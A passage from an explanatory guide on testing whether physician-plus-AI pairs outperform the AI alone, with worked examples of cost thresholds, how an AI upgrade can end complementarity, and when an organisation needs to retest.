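where $\lambda$ is the smallest gain that would justify one unit of cost. Suppose a pair gains 3 points over the AI alone and takes 2 extra minutes per case. If the hospital requires at least 1 point per minute, the net gain is 1 point. If it requires 2 points per minute, the net gain is −1, and the extra work isn't worthwhile. The choice of $\lambda$ is a judgement about priorities, so the hospital should make it before seeing the results and publish it with them.

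### When the AI improves after the test

Improving the AI can end complementarity even if the pair's decisions get better. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of cases and an AI on 82%. Only the AI is right on 12% of cases, and only the physician is right on 10%. When the AI disagrees with her, she adopts its advice 60% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The pair is then right on 80 + 7.2 − 2 = 85.2% of cases, more than either alone.

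A new version of the AI is right on 92% of cases. Now only the AI is right on 15% and only the physician on 3%. If she treats its advice the same way as before, the pair is right on 80 + 9 − 0.6 = 88.4% of cases. Her patients get better decisions than before, but the pair is 3.6 points less accurate than the AI alone. For the pair to beat the AI, she would have to adopt its advice in more than 84% of the cases where only the AI is right, without accepting more wrong advice. This example illustrates the capability thresholds described earlier.

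Such changes can happen in less time than it takes to run a large trial. Margondai and colleagues report that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level on a task to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. On a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models overtook the specialists within about a year.

An organisation doesn't need to repeat the whole test after every AI update. It can first run the new AI on the stored items, as described earlier, to see how much the person could still add. If the person could add a useful amount, the pair needs a new test on fresh items, because people may rely on the new AI differently. If the person could add almost nothing, there is little point in testing for complementarity again.
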